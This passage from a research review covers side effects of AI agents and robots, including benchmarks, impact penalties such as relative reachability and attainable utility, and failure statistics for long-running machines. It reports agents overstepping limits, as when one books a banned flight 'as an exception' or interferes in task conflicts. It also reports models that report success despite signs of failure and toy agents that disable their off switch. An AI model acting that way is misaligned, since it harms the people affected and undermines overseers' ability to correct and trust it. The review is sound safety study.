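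The program around the model also affected its decisions. When the same model was given the same case in Claude Code and OpenCode, it interfered when run in one program but not the other in 17.9 per cent of comparisons. In one conflict over a communication channel, the model refused to shut down the existing task in Claude Code but shut it down in OpenCode. A company that switches programs therefore can't assume that a model's takeover rate will stay the same.

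These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in everyday use. Xie and colleagues deliberately created every conflict, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test. Nobody has established how common such conflicts are in ordinary work, but if one task in a hundred involved one, a takeover rate of 44.5 per cent would mean damage in fewer than one task in two hundred. SABench's rates have the same limitation because its designers put a trap in every task. Both benchmarks also start each run afresh, so they can't measure damage that builds up while an agent keeps running.

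An experiment with older models suggests that agents break more rules when the permitted ways of completing a task are blocked. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks with firm rules, then made the rules hard to follow. In one case, the user had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m. The policy banned flights, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying the alternatives, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception".

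Under such pressure, GPT-4o's average score for keeping the rules fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro also kept fewer rules under pressure, but it achieved fewer goals. Newer models have replaced both, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### Household robots

Comparable measurements on physical robots doing household tasks are scarce. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) calls the shortage of real-world data a major bottleneck and notes that no standard benchmark measures how well robots limit the impact of their failures. Some related benchmarks measure other things, such as *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), which mainly concerns whether robots refuse instructions that would cause harm.

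*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) collected about 2,300 videos of real robots handling objects. A harmful event, such as a collision, a spill or damage to an object, occurred in 33.2 per cent of them. Of the successful attempts, 38.9 per cent involved harm, a repeated try or both. But some of the 23 sources of the videos exist specifically to collect failures, so 33.2 per cent isn't the rate at which a robot would cause harm in a home.

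Automatic monitoring would miss much of this harm. Navasardyan and colleagues asked eleven models to grade the videos. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly graded only about a third of the clips that showed severe harm or at least three repeated tries.

A robot can complete a task by luck. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that opens too early and drops an object, which happens to land in the right place. A test that checks only the object's final position counts this as a success.

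Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, measured the gap between success and safe success by adding damage to two household simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever force, heat or liquid goes beyond its limit:

damage = sensitivity × (load − limit)

One test used GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, with no extra training on the tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92 per cent of attempts but did so without damage in only 4 per cent. It turned on a stove in 88 per cent of attempts and did so safely in 8 per cent. The safety figures count damage to the door and the robot as well as to nearby objects, and they depend on limits that people set by hand for each object.

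Balaji and colleagues then ran a small test with a physical robot arm, which had to put a cereal box on a shelf near fragile objects and pour water near a laptop. When trained on ordinary demonstrations, the arm completed 70 per cent of its 20 trials but completed only 5 per cent (one trial) safely. When trained without the demonstrations that caused damage, it completed 75 per cent of its trials and completed 65 per cent safely. Twenty trials are too few to give a precise rate, but the difference is large.

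Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, come closest to measuring harm to things outside the task. They tested the two leading entries from a 2025 competition on 20 simulated household chores. The competition scores only the final state of the objects the robot has to move or change, so a robot loses no points for dropping the chopping board while making lunch. Rasouli and colleagues also counted how often a supporting object, such as the board, fell or moved more than 10 centimetres. The winning entry averaged 0.35 such violations per task and the runner-up 0.31. Both figures exclude objects that had no part in the chore.

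The robots' low skill probably kept these numbers down. The two entries achieved only about a quarter and a fifth of their goals and often failed to grasp an object or reach the right place, so they had little opportunity to damage anything. A somewhat better robot could cause more damage, as the half-competent agents in SafeLife did.

Language models can also control robot arms directly. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including some newer than those in SABench or ClashBench, on simulated tasks with hidden traps. In one group of tasks, the agent had to fix things that had gone wrong along the way, such as items knocked out of place. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 70 per cent of these tests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 66.7 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had a takeover rate of 45.9 per cent in ClashBench, succeeded in none.

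The newer models are clearly better at repairing a disturbance when the task requires it, but this doesn't show whether they would avoid causing one or repair it without being asked. The models also often detected subtle signs of failure, explained them away and reported success.

Newer models can also do too much. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests agents in a simulated home where they control a robot and connected devices. The agents generally intervened wrongly more often than they failed to intervene when they should have. The highest-scoring model, Astra, shut off the water even after it had obtained evidence that a can had tipped over. Gemma frequently failed to act when it needed to, so making an agent more reluctant to intervene would not be enough to make it safe.

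## Can an agent be trained to leave the rest of the world alone?

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so researchers have looked for a general way to discourage an agent from changing things it doesn't need to change. The best-studied method is the impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world beyond its task. In simulated worlds, one such penalty cut side effects by a quarter to three-quarters. Penalties are much harder to apply to an agent that runs for years among people, because its surroundings would change even if it did nothing.

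### Reward minus change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the agent's action, r is the reward for the task, and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. The designers measure change against the baseline state s′ₜ₊₁. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β is the weight on that difference.

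The weight, β, lets an agent make changes that its task requires. Suppose a robot gains 1 point by taking a short cut that breaks a vase and 100 points by making an omelette, and that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a change of size 1. With β at 10, each change carries a penalty of 10 points, so the robot goes round the vase but still breaks the eggs. A strict ban on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

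An evolutionary algorithm could do the same by subtracting the total penalty over a trial from the fitness. Lehman suggested in 2019 that evolutionary researchers might adapt such penalties, but the experiments with penalties described below all used reinforcement learning or language models.

### Measuring a change by what it rules out

The simplest measure of change counts the things that differ from the baseline. It treats a chair that someone could push back in a second the same as a broken one. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which states of the world the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

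R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, and N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y. E is the average over chance events. The discount factor γᵣ is above 0 and at most 1, and when it is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. R is 1 if the world is already in state y and 0 if the agent can never reach y.

One possible penalty is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state:

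d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states and |S| is their number. For each state s, the formula compares how reachable s is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. It counts only losses in reachability.

If a room has two vases that nobody can repair and γᵣ is 1, all four possible states of the room are reachable while both vases are whole. If the agent breaks one vase, two states remain reachable and the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, only one state remains reachable and the penalty is 0.75. In general, k broken vases give a penalty of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so each vase adds half as much as the one before it. The tenth adds about 0.001, so the penalty gives an agent that has already broken nine almost no reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with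 weights learned from people.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

R(s, a) − (λ/|ℛ|) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the penalty. ℛ is a set of auxiliary reward functions, extra goals that the agent never has to pursue, and |ℛ| is their number. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards discounted. The action ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose that breaking a vase lowers the value of one auxiliary goal from 10 to 0 and of another from 10 to 9. The average change is 5.5, so the agent loses 5.5λ.

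Turner and colleagues generate these goals at random, and Turner (2022) explains why this might work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. Designers usually correct a reward function several times after watching what the agent does. They can easily correct a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but if it breaks expensive equipment, a better reward function can't undo the damage. Spilt paint or a broken machine interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended.

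The argument is weaker for things that matter to people but hardly affect what the agent can do. A robot that shreds a private letter may still be able to pursue nearly all its auxiliary goals.

Because of the absolute value bars, the formula penalises any change, including a gain. Krakovna and colleagues tested the effect of penalising gains in a small world where the agent could disable its own off switch. When they measured the penalty against a world in which the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. But a penalty on gains also discourages useful improvements.

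### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can matter more than the measure of change. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

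In one of their test worlds, a vase sits on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To see what each baseline rewards, suppose the vase would break at step 4 if nobody touched it. The agent lifts it off at step 1 and can then leave it alone or put it back on the belt. If the agent puts it back, the vase breaks at step 6. As a simplified penalty, the agent loses a point at every step where the vase's condition, whole or broken, differs from its condition in the baseline.

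| Baseline | Points if the agent leaves the vase off | Points if it puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 50 | 35 |
| Inaction | 33 | 48 |
| Stepwise inaction, present state only | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise inaction, with a look ahead | 49 | 48 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent does best by collecting its reward and then destroying the vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as an unwanted change at every step from 4 to 20. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

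The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but a simple version of it doesn't penalize delayed damage. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still whole. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent never loses a point. Krakovna and colleagues correct this by simulating two futures, one after the action and one without it, and assuming in both that the agent does nothing further. In the last row of the table, the agent loses a point for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. It would lose one point for saving the vase and another for putting it back, so it leaves the vase alone.

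The starting-state baseline works for the vase but fails in a second test world, a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An eaten dish can't return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, even though it can reach its own goal just as quickly without interfering.

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in these worlds for 10,000 episodes and scored them on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour each world was built to reveal. Agents without a penalty scored 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi. Adding relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered the sushi score to 0, and adding its usual, discounted version with the inaction baseline lowered the vase score to 0. A badly chosen penalty thus caused harm that agents without one mostly avoided. With the stepwise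 baseline and a look ahead, both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in every world where the researchers tested them this way.

These worlds were tiny, and the researchers gave the agent a perfect simulator of what would have happened without its actions. The stepwise baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but a car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* describes a worse possibility, in which the agent concludes that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would need a different default for each job.

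### Penalties in SafeLife

SafeLife, the simulated world of living and dead cells, was a harder test. Its designers first tried a simple starting-state penalty, which took points from the agent for every cell that differed from its original value. In grids that didn't change by themselves, the penalty reduced side effects, but agents also completed less of the task. On one task, building living cells, a moderate penalty weight lowered the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48 to 42 per cent. Doubling the weight lowered them to 0.13 and 27 per cent.

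The same penalty failed in grids with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The agents were supposed to remove red cells and could ignore the yellow ones. Without a penalty, their disturbance of the yellow patterns scored 0.09, about the same as when no agent touches them. With a mild penalty, the score rose to 0.91 and the average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. As in the sushi problem, every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agents destroyed the patterns to keep the grid as it was at the start.

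Turner and colleagues then tested attainable utility in four SafeLife tasks. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal from different situations. For most of the tasks, it then trained on the task itself for 3.9 million steps, while the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with others trained by the same method, proximal policy optimisation, without a penalty.

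| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build cells among spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners matters most for open worlds, because grids with spawners change by themselves. In those grids, an agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. The agent with the attainable-utility penalty earned more than the unpenalised one and disturbed fewer than half as many green cells. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn, since it shouldn't help an agent that already performs its task perfectly.

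The evidence is limited because Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same grids used for training, eight at a time. Side effects tended to rise when agents were trained on more grids, but stayed below those of unpenalised agents. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than expected, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When the penalty's weight was five times its usual final value, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

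In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a cautious agent only to keep SafeLife's side-effect signal low. A second agent learned the task and lost points when its choice of actions differed too much from the cautious agent's. In grids without spawners, a cautious agent trained on one task could guide agents on another without further training, and the guided agents performed their tasks at least as well as agents with the simple penalty. A company could in principle reuse one cautious agent for many jobs. But a designer still has to define what counts as a side effect, and the method carries that definition from task to task.

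### Newer work on penalties

Researchers haven't settled on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected result if the agent always handed the decision to a person. For a self-driving car, handing over control would be a better baseline than inaction, which could mean letting go of the wheel, but only while someone is there to take over.

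For language-model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent works. It assumes that some default action is always safe.

Attainable utility also protects the options of a single agent, but many companies now run several agents that depend on one another. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene as the group of agents grows. It calls for theory on when this is possible but doesn't offer a working method.

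### Penalties over months and years

Designers usually apply an impact penalty during training. If they then freeze the controller, the agent keeps behaving as it learned to while the building changes, and nothing measures its impact any longer. If they keep training the agent with the penalty, they need a baseline that still makes sense after months of work.

A baseline taken from the starting state becomes outdated as the environment changes. An office that a robot entered in January may have different desks and people by December, and the penalty would count all these differences against the robot. The robot could then raise its score by moving the desks back to where they were. The designers could record a new baseline every night, but that baseline would include anything the robot had broken during the day.

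The inaction baseline requires a simulation of the whole year without the robot. Even in SafeLife, tiny uncertainties can completely change how a grid develops, so SafeLife measures side effects by averaging over 1,000 simulated states. People make the simulation even harder because they adapt to the robot. Office workers with a cleaning robot may stop emptying their own bins, and the penalty would then compare the real office with a simulated one where they still do.

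Stepwise inaction is better suited to long operation, as *SafeLife 1.0* notes, because it measures only the effects of the latest action. For the same reason, the penalty doesn't limit total damage, and small changes can add up. Suppose a robot earns 0.02 points each time it takes a short cut and loses 0.01 for scuffing the wall on the way. It gains by taking the short cut every time, and after 1,000 trips it is 10 points ahead and the wall is ruined.

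Looking ahead doesn't fully solve the problem of delayed effects either. Krakovna and colleagues' method gives later differences less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, damage that begins 1,000 steps after an action counts for about 0.004 per cent as much as the same damage now. A higher discount factor would give distant damage more weight, but the agent would then need accurate predictions over a longer period. In a shared environment, it would have to predict how people would respond to its actions.

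Turner and colleagues warn that their method affects only the agent's final behaviour, and that the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training. This matters most in embodied evolution, where the robots learn in the real world and have no simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise.

### Accepting a good enough score

Satisficing agents stop trying to improve once their score is good enough. Lehman lists satisficing as another idea that evolutionary researchers could borrow, reasoning that side effects often result from extreme optimisation. An evolutionary algorithm could satisfice by treating every genome above a set score as equally fit. Selection would then no longer favour a robot that clips the furniture to save one more second.

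A related method, the quantiliser, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary ways of crossing a room would break a vase, and the robot picks at random from the best-scoring 10 per cent. Even if every harmful route falls within that 10 per cent, the chance of breaking the vase is at most one in 100. In general, choosing from the best fraction q makes harm at most 1/q times as likely as in ordinary behaviour.

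The guarantee covers each choice separately. A robot that crosses 1,000 rooms in a year could still break up to 10 vases on average, so the method only delays the problem unless ordinary behaviour is extremely safe. Designers also need a source of ordinary behaviour. Recordings of people could provide one for an office robot, but the random movements of a newly created genome could not. Krakovna and colleagues add that quantilisers help prevent side effects but don't provide a way to measure them.

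### Learning from examples and corrections

People can also teach an agent what to leave alone by demonstrating a task, rating the agent's behaviour or correcting it. Krakovna and colleagues thought it was unclear whether such teaching would get an agent to avoid side effects in general. They expected that to depend on how varied the teaching was and how well the agent could generalise from it.

A recent experiment with language-model agents supports their caution. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to act as office assistants with 18 tools for calendars, email, contacts and tasks. They labelled every tool by its effect. Reading a calendar changes nothing, moving a meeting is reversible, and sending an email is irreversible. The agents had to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, and a program used the labels to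 check whether they asked.

Before training, the model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it took none, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 53 to 99 per cent. A second test used 547 tasks in an online shop, with 17 tools that were new to the model. In this test the untrained model acted without confirmation 7 times, and the trained versions did so 24 to 37 times, depending on which public examples had been mixed into their training data. When asked to buy an item, the trained versions paid without confirmation in about half or more of the cases.

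Unconfirmed actions in the shop also rose in three other small models, from 1 or 2 before training to between 6 and 45 afterwards. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the habit of asking for confirmation had become tied to particular tool names. Writing each tool's effect into its description and varying the names during training reduced the count for Qwen3-4B only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

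More cautious training often made the agents less useful, as heavy penalties did in SafeLife. A method that contrasts good actions with bad ones cut unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but the completion rate fell by nearly 17 percentage points. After training that also included examples where the right answer was to decline because a tool was missing, Falcon3-3B almost stopped using tools in the shop, going from 6.2 calls per task to 0.01. Qwen3-4B instead took more irreversible actions without asking. These models are far smaller than the best current ones, which may generalise better from examples.

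An agent that runs continuously will keep meeting new tools and objects, so its training will go out of date unless people keep teaching it. People can correct a mistake only after the agent has made it, which is why Turner wants agents to preserve their options until then. Krakovna and colleagues suggest combining a penalty for side effects with human feedback, so that people would need to give less feedback.

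Some methods try to infer what people want without asking them. Krakovna and colleagues describe one by Shah and colleagues that treats the starting state as evidence. If a busy room contains intact vases, people have probably taken care not to break them, so the agent should too. This inference is sensible when the agent arrives, but it becomes less reliable as the agent's own actions shape the room. Another method, inverse reward design, treats the reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the training environment and makes the agent careful about anything it didn't encounter there. This can protect a vase that first appears after training, but not one that was present during training and that the designers ignored.

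### Breeding robots by hand

In interactive evolution, a person chooses which candidates have offspring. If that person sees a robot knock over a plant, they can reject the robot even if nobody thought to include plants in the fitness function.

A breeder's work is slow and monotonous, and Lehman identifies user fatigue as the main obstacle. The battery-powered robots described at the start took 20,000 trials to evolve. A breeder who needed 15 seconds to judge each trial would take about 83 hours. A tired breeder may also miss damage, and nobody can reject a robot for damage that happens out of view or after the trial.

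Lehman mentions two ways to reduce the breeder's work. One is to divide it among many people, who may disagree about what matters. The other is to train a model to predict the breeder's choices and let it judge most of the candidates. But the model's predictions then become a score that evolution can exploit. They are also based on what the breeder happened to see, so they may be wrong about new kinds of damage.

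Continuous operation makes evaluator fatigue much worse. A population of robots that keeps reproducing would need someone to judge new controllers for as long as it runs, and the controllers would act in the real world before anyone had judged them. Interactive evolution is better suited to the period before deployment, when a person can watch each candidate and the number of generations is limited.

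### Putting breakable things in the arena

Lehman also proposes that the simulations in which agents evolve should include things that can go wrong. A robot that has never encountered a vase has had no chance to learn to avoid one. If the simulation included vases, designers could subtract breakages from the fitness score, and selection would favour robots that went round the vases.

The robot-arm results in OopsieVerse suggest that recording damage can help, but they come from a learned agent in settings similar to those it trained in. Lehman describes side effects as an under-studied problem for evolved agents.

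The main risk is that agents learn to spare only the objects that their designers thought to include. *SafeLife 1.0* calls this "safety by overfitting". Its designers left the green cells out of the reward on purpose and say that penalizing damage to them specifically would be cheating, because they want to test whether an agent leaves alone things that nobody has mentioned. Designers of evolved robots could follow the same rule by selecting robots that are careful with one set of objects and testing them with another. If the robots spare the vases from their training but crush a pair of spectacles in the test, they have learned to spare vases but not fragile things in general.

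Evolution might help to build such tests. Lehman notes that some evolutionary methods search for many different solutions instead of a single best one, and suggests using them to find rare situations in which a system fails. A population of rooms could then evolve alongside a population of robots, so that the robots kept meeting arrangements of furniture that no designer had planned. After deployment, engineers could add each new kind of accident to the simulation and test later controllers against it before release. The simulation would still lag behind conditions in the building, because someone has to notice an accident before adding it.

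## Why does running continuously change the risk?

An agent that does damage once in 10,000 hours on average will almost certainly get through a 20-hour trial without doing any. If it runs day and night for a year, it will more likely than not do damage at least once. This is true even if the agent doesn't change, because a longer run contains more hours in which something can go wrong. A long run also lacks several conditions that keep a trial safe. In a trial, someone resets the arena between runs and watches what happens, the surroundings stay the same, and the agent starts fresh each time.

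### Exposure

Suppose that an agent has the same probability p of causing harm in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. It gets through one hour without harm with probability 1 − p, and through n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm in n hours is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance grows as follows.

| Running time | Hours | Chance of at least one harm |
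|---|---|---|
| A short trial | 20 | 0.2% |
| A week | 168 | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 720 | 6.9% |
| A year | 8,760 | 58% |
| Five years | 43,800 | 98.7% |

A company that ran 100 such machines for a year would see about 88 harms on average (100 × 8,760 ÷ 10,000). The formula counts a scratched wall and a broken leg as one harm each, so each kind of harm needs a separate p.

A longer run also gets more work done. If every hour is equally risky, a year of operation causes no more harm per cleaned office than the trial did, so longer exposure alone is not a reason to avoid running the machine. But the owner still has to plan for 88 harms that the trial did not reveal.

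### How little a clean record proves

In practice, we have to estimate p from a test. If the test runs for n hours without harm, we can be 95 per cent confident, by the statistical rule of three, that the hourly rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the value of p at which the chance of n hours without harm, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.05. Solving for p gives approximately 3/n when n is large.

A 20-hour trial without harm is compatible with a harm about every seven hours. After 300 hours without harm, the upper limit on the chance of harm is 1 in 100 per hour. One machine running continuously at that limit would cause about 88 harms a year. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 per hour, testers need about 30,000 hours without harm, which is almost three and a half years for one machine.

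The rule also applies to actions. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) labelled a collection of 1,965 outputs from AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, as safe after reading 100 at random and finding none unsafe. They acknowledged that the labels were noisy. By the rule of three, up to about 3 per cent of the outputs, or nearly 60, could still have been unsafe.

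Medical researchers have the same problem when a side effect never appears in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters because the rule holds only if observers notice every harm. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n.

Drug researchers also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For a robot, the subgroups could be places. If it has run for 30,000 hours without causing harm but spent only 300 of them near stairs, its hourly rate of harm near stairs could still be as high as 1 in 100.

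Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the best-known calculation of this kind. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a single death to show that they were at least that safe. They used the formula

C = 1 − Rⁿ

where C is the level of confidence, R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, and n is the number of miles. With C at 95 per cent, the answer is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

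That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. When Kalra and Paddock made these estimates, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Driverless fleets have since driven far more, but the arithmetic still applies to any new machine with a small fleet. Testing also gets harder as machines improve, because rarer failures take longer to measure. Common failures need much less testing, and Kalra and Paddock reckoned that a few million miles could show that rates of injuries and crashes were acceptable.

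### When one hour affects the next

All these calculations assume that the risk is the same in every hour and doesn't depend on what happened in other hours. That assumption fails in several ways, some of which make a long run safer than the formula predicts.

Machines that run the same controller have the same blind spots. Suppose the 100 robots can't detect a certain kind of glass door, and a builder installs that door in every office in the same month. The long-run average may still be 88 harms a year, but most of those harms could come in a single week, after years without any.

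Risk also varies between settings. Suppose half the offices are completely safe and the other half carry a risk of 2 in 10,000 per hour. The average is still 1 in 10,000, and 100 robots still cause about 88 harms a year. But the chance that a randomly chosen robot causes at least one harm in a year falls from 58 per cent to 41 per cent, because the harms are concentrated in the risky offices. Testing in a safe office, for however long, would not detect the risk in the others.

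Mixed settings can also make a constant risk look like a falling one. After a year, most of the risky offices have had an accident, so the offices with clean records are mostly safe. Their average hourly rate is about 0.3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 across all offices at the start, although no robot has become safer.

This has complicated research on how language-model agents fail. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. Ord dropped the idea in 2026 because later analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on.

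Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk of failure changes as an agent proceeds. The curve usually fitted to them could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, just as the mixture of offices produced an apparent decline. It could even come from tasks whose risk rises as the agent proceeds. Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations by showing how much the tasks themselves differ. All this work concerns failure to complete a task, not harm to other things, but it is a reason not to infer from short tests that long runs will be either safer or more dangerous.

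Testers often save time by running many machines at once. A hundred robots can accumulate 30,000 hours in 12.5 days, which would take one robot more than three years. But the fleet's hours all come from the first 12.5 days of operation, so they aren't equivalent to one robot's three years and can't reveal anything that takes a month to develop.

### Damage that builds up

A cleaning robot might nudge a heavy cabinet by a tenth of a millimetre each time it passes. No single nudge does any harm, and nobody watching for an hour would see the cabinet move. After 1,000 passes, though, it has moved 10 centimetres and may block a fire door. In a trial, someone would put the furniture back between runs, so the cabinet would never get that far. The exposure formula can't describe this kind of damage, because the harm builds up over many hours instead of happening in any particular one.

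Software agents can damage documents in a similar way. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave language models real documents from 52 fields of work and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse. For example, a model had to split a non-profit's accounts ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original. Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrected mistakes along the way.

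The best models available in April 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25 per cent of the content by the end. The damage came mainly from occasional severe errors, which the models carried forward into later edits without warning the user. The table below gives the average similarity to the original document, out of 100. The last column is a projection that assumes every round trip does the same proportional damage as the first.

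| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Projected after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. The projection is too pessimistic for all four models, by 25 points for Kimi K2.5. Differences between documents may explain part of this error. Most of the models edited Python code without loss, while other kinds of document deteriorated badly, so the average falls more slowly once the fragile documents have taken most of their damage.

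Newer models may corrupt less, and users could catch many errors by comparing each version with a backup. But four of the models scored a further 6 points lower on average when they had basic tools for editing files and running code. Backups also work only for things that can be copied, such as a ledger, so they can't undo physical damage such as a scratch on a table.

Some problems appear only long after their cause. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on jobs that took a median of 97 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or sending a command. The task stayed the same while an automated search altered what the agents would find in their environment. The researchers examined 10,000 runs in which the altered material eventually led to an unsafe action.

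In these runs, the agent typically used the altered material 23 per cent of the way through the job and first did something unsafe at 64 per cent. The median delay between the two was 37 actions, and in about three-quarters of the runs it was at least 20. Six earlier safety benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined had medians of 1 to 15 tool calls, so a typical task in any of them would have ended before most of these delayed effects appeared. In some runs the agent correctly checked for danger early on but didn't check again after its surroundings had changed.

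The delays indicate how long a problem can stay hidden, but not how often an agent in ordinary use would have one, because the search was designed to make agents fail. The delays also make accidents harder to investigate, since someone who reviews only the last few actions before the harm will probably not find its cause.

### Supervisors with nothing to do

A person can watch a short trial closely. Watching one machine around the clock takes more than four full-time workers, if each works 2,000 hours a year. If the machine does harm once in 10,000 hours, each worker will see it happen about once every five years.

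People are bad at watching for rare signals over long periods. In the 1940s and 1950s, Mackworth found that radar operators and others doing this work missed more signals as time went on. According to *Underload on the Road*, which applies this research to partly automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off. The decline is more likely when signals are rare and the task demands little. Making a machine more reliable creates both conditions, so it can make the person supervising the machine more likely to miss a failure when one occurs.

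A supervisor must also be able to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of many experiments. As machines did more of the work, people had less to do and routine performance improved, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that drivers whose attention has lapsed are also likely to start doing something else. They must then stop doing it before they can respond.

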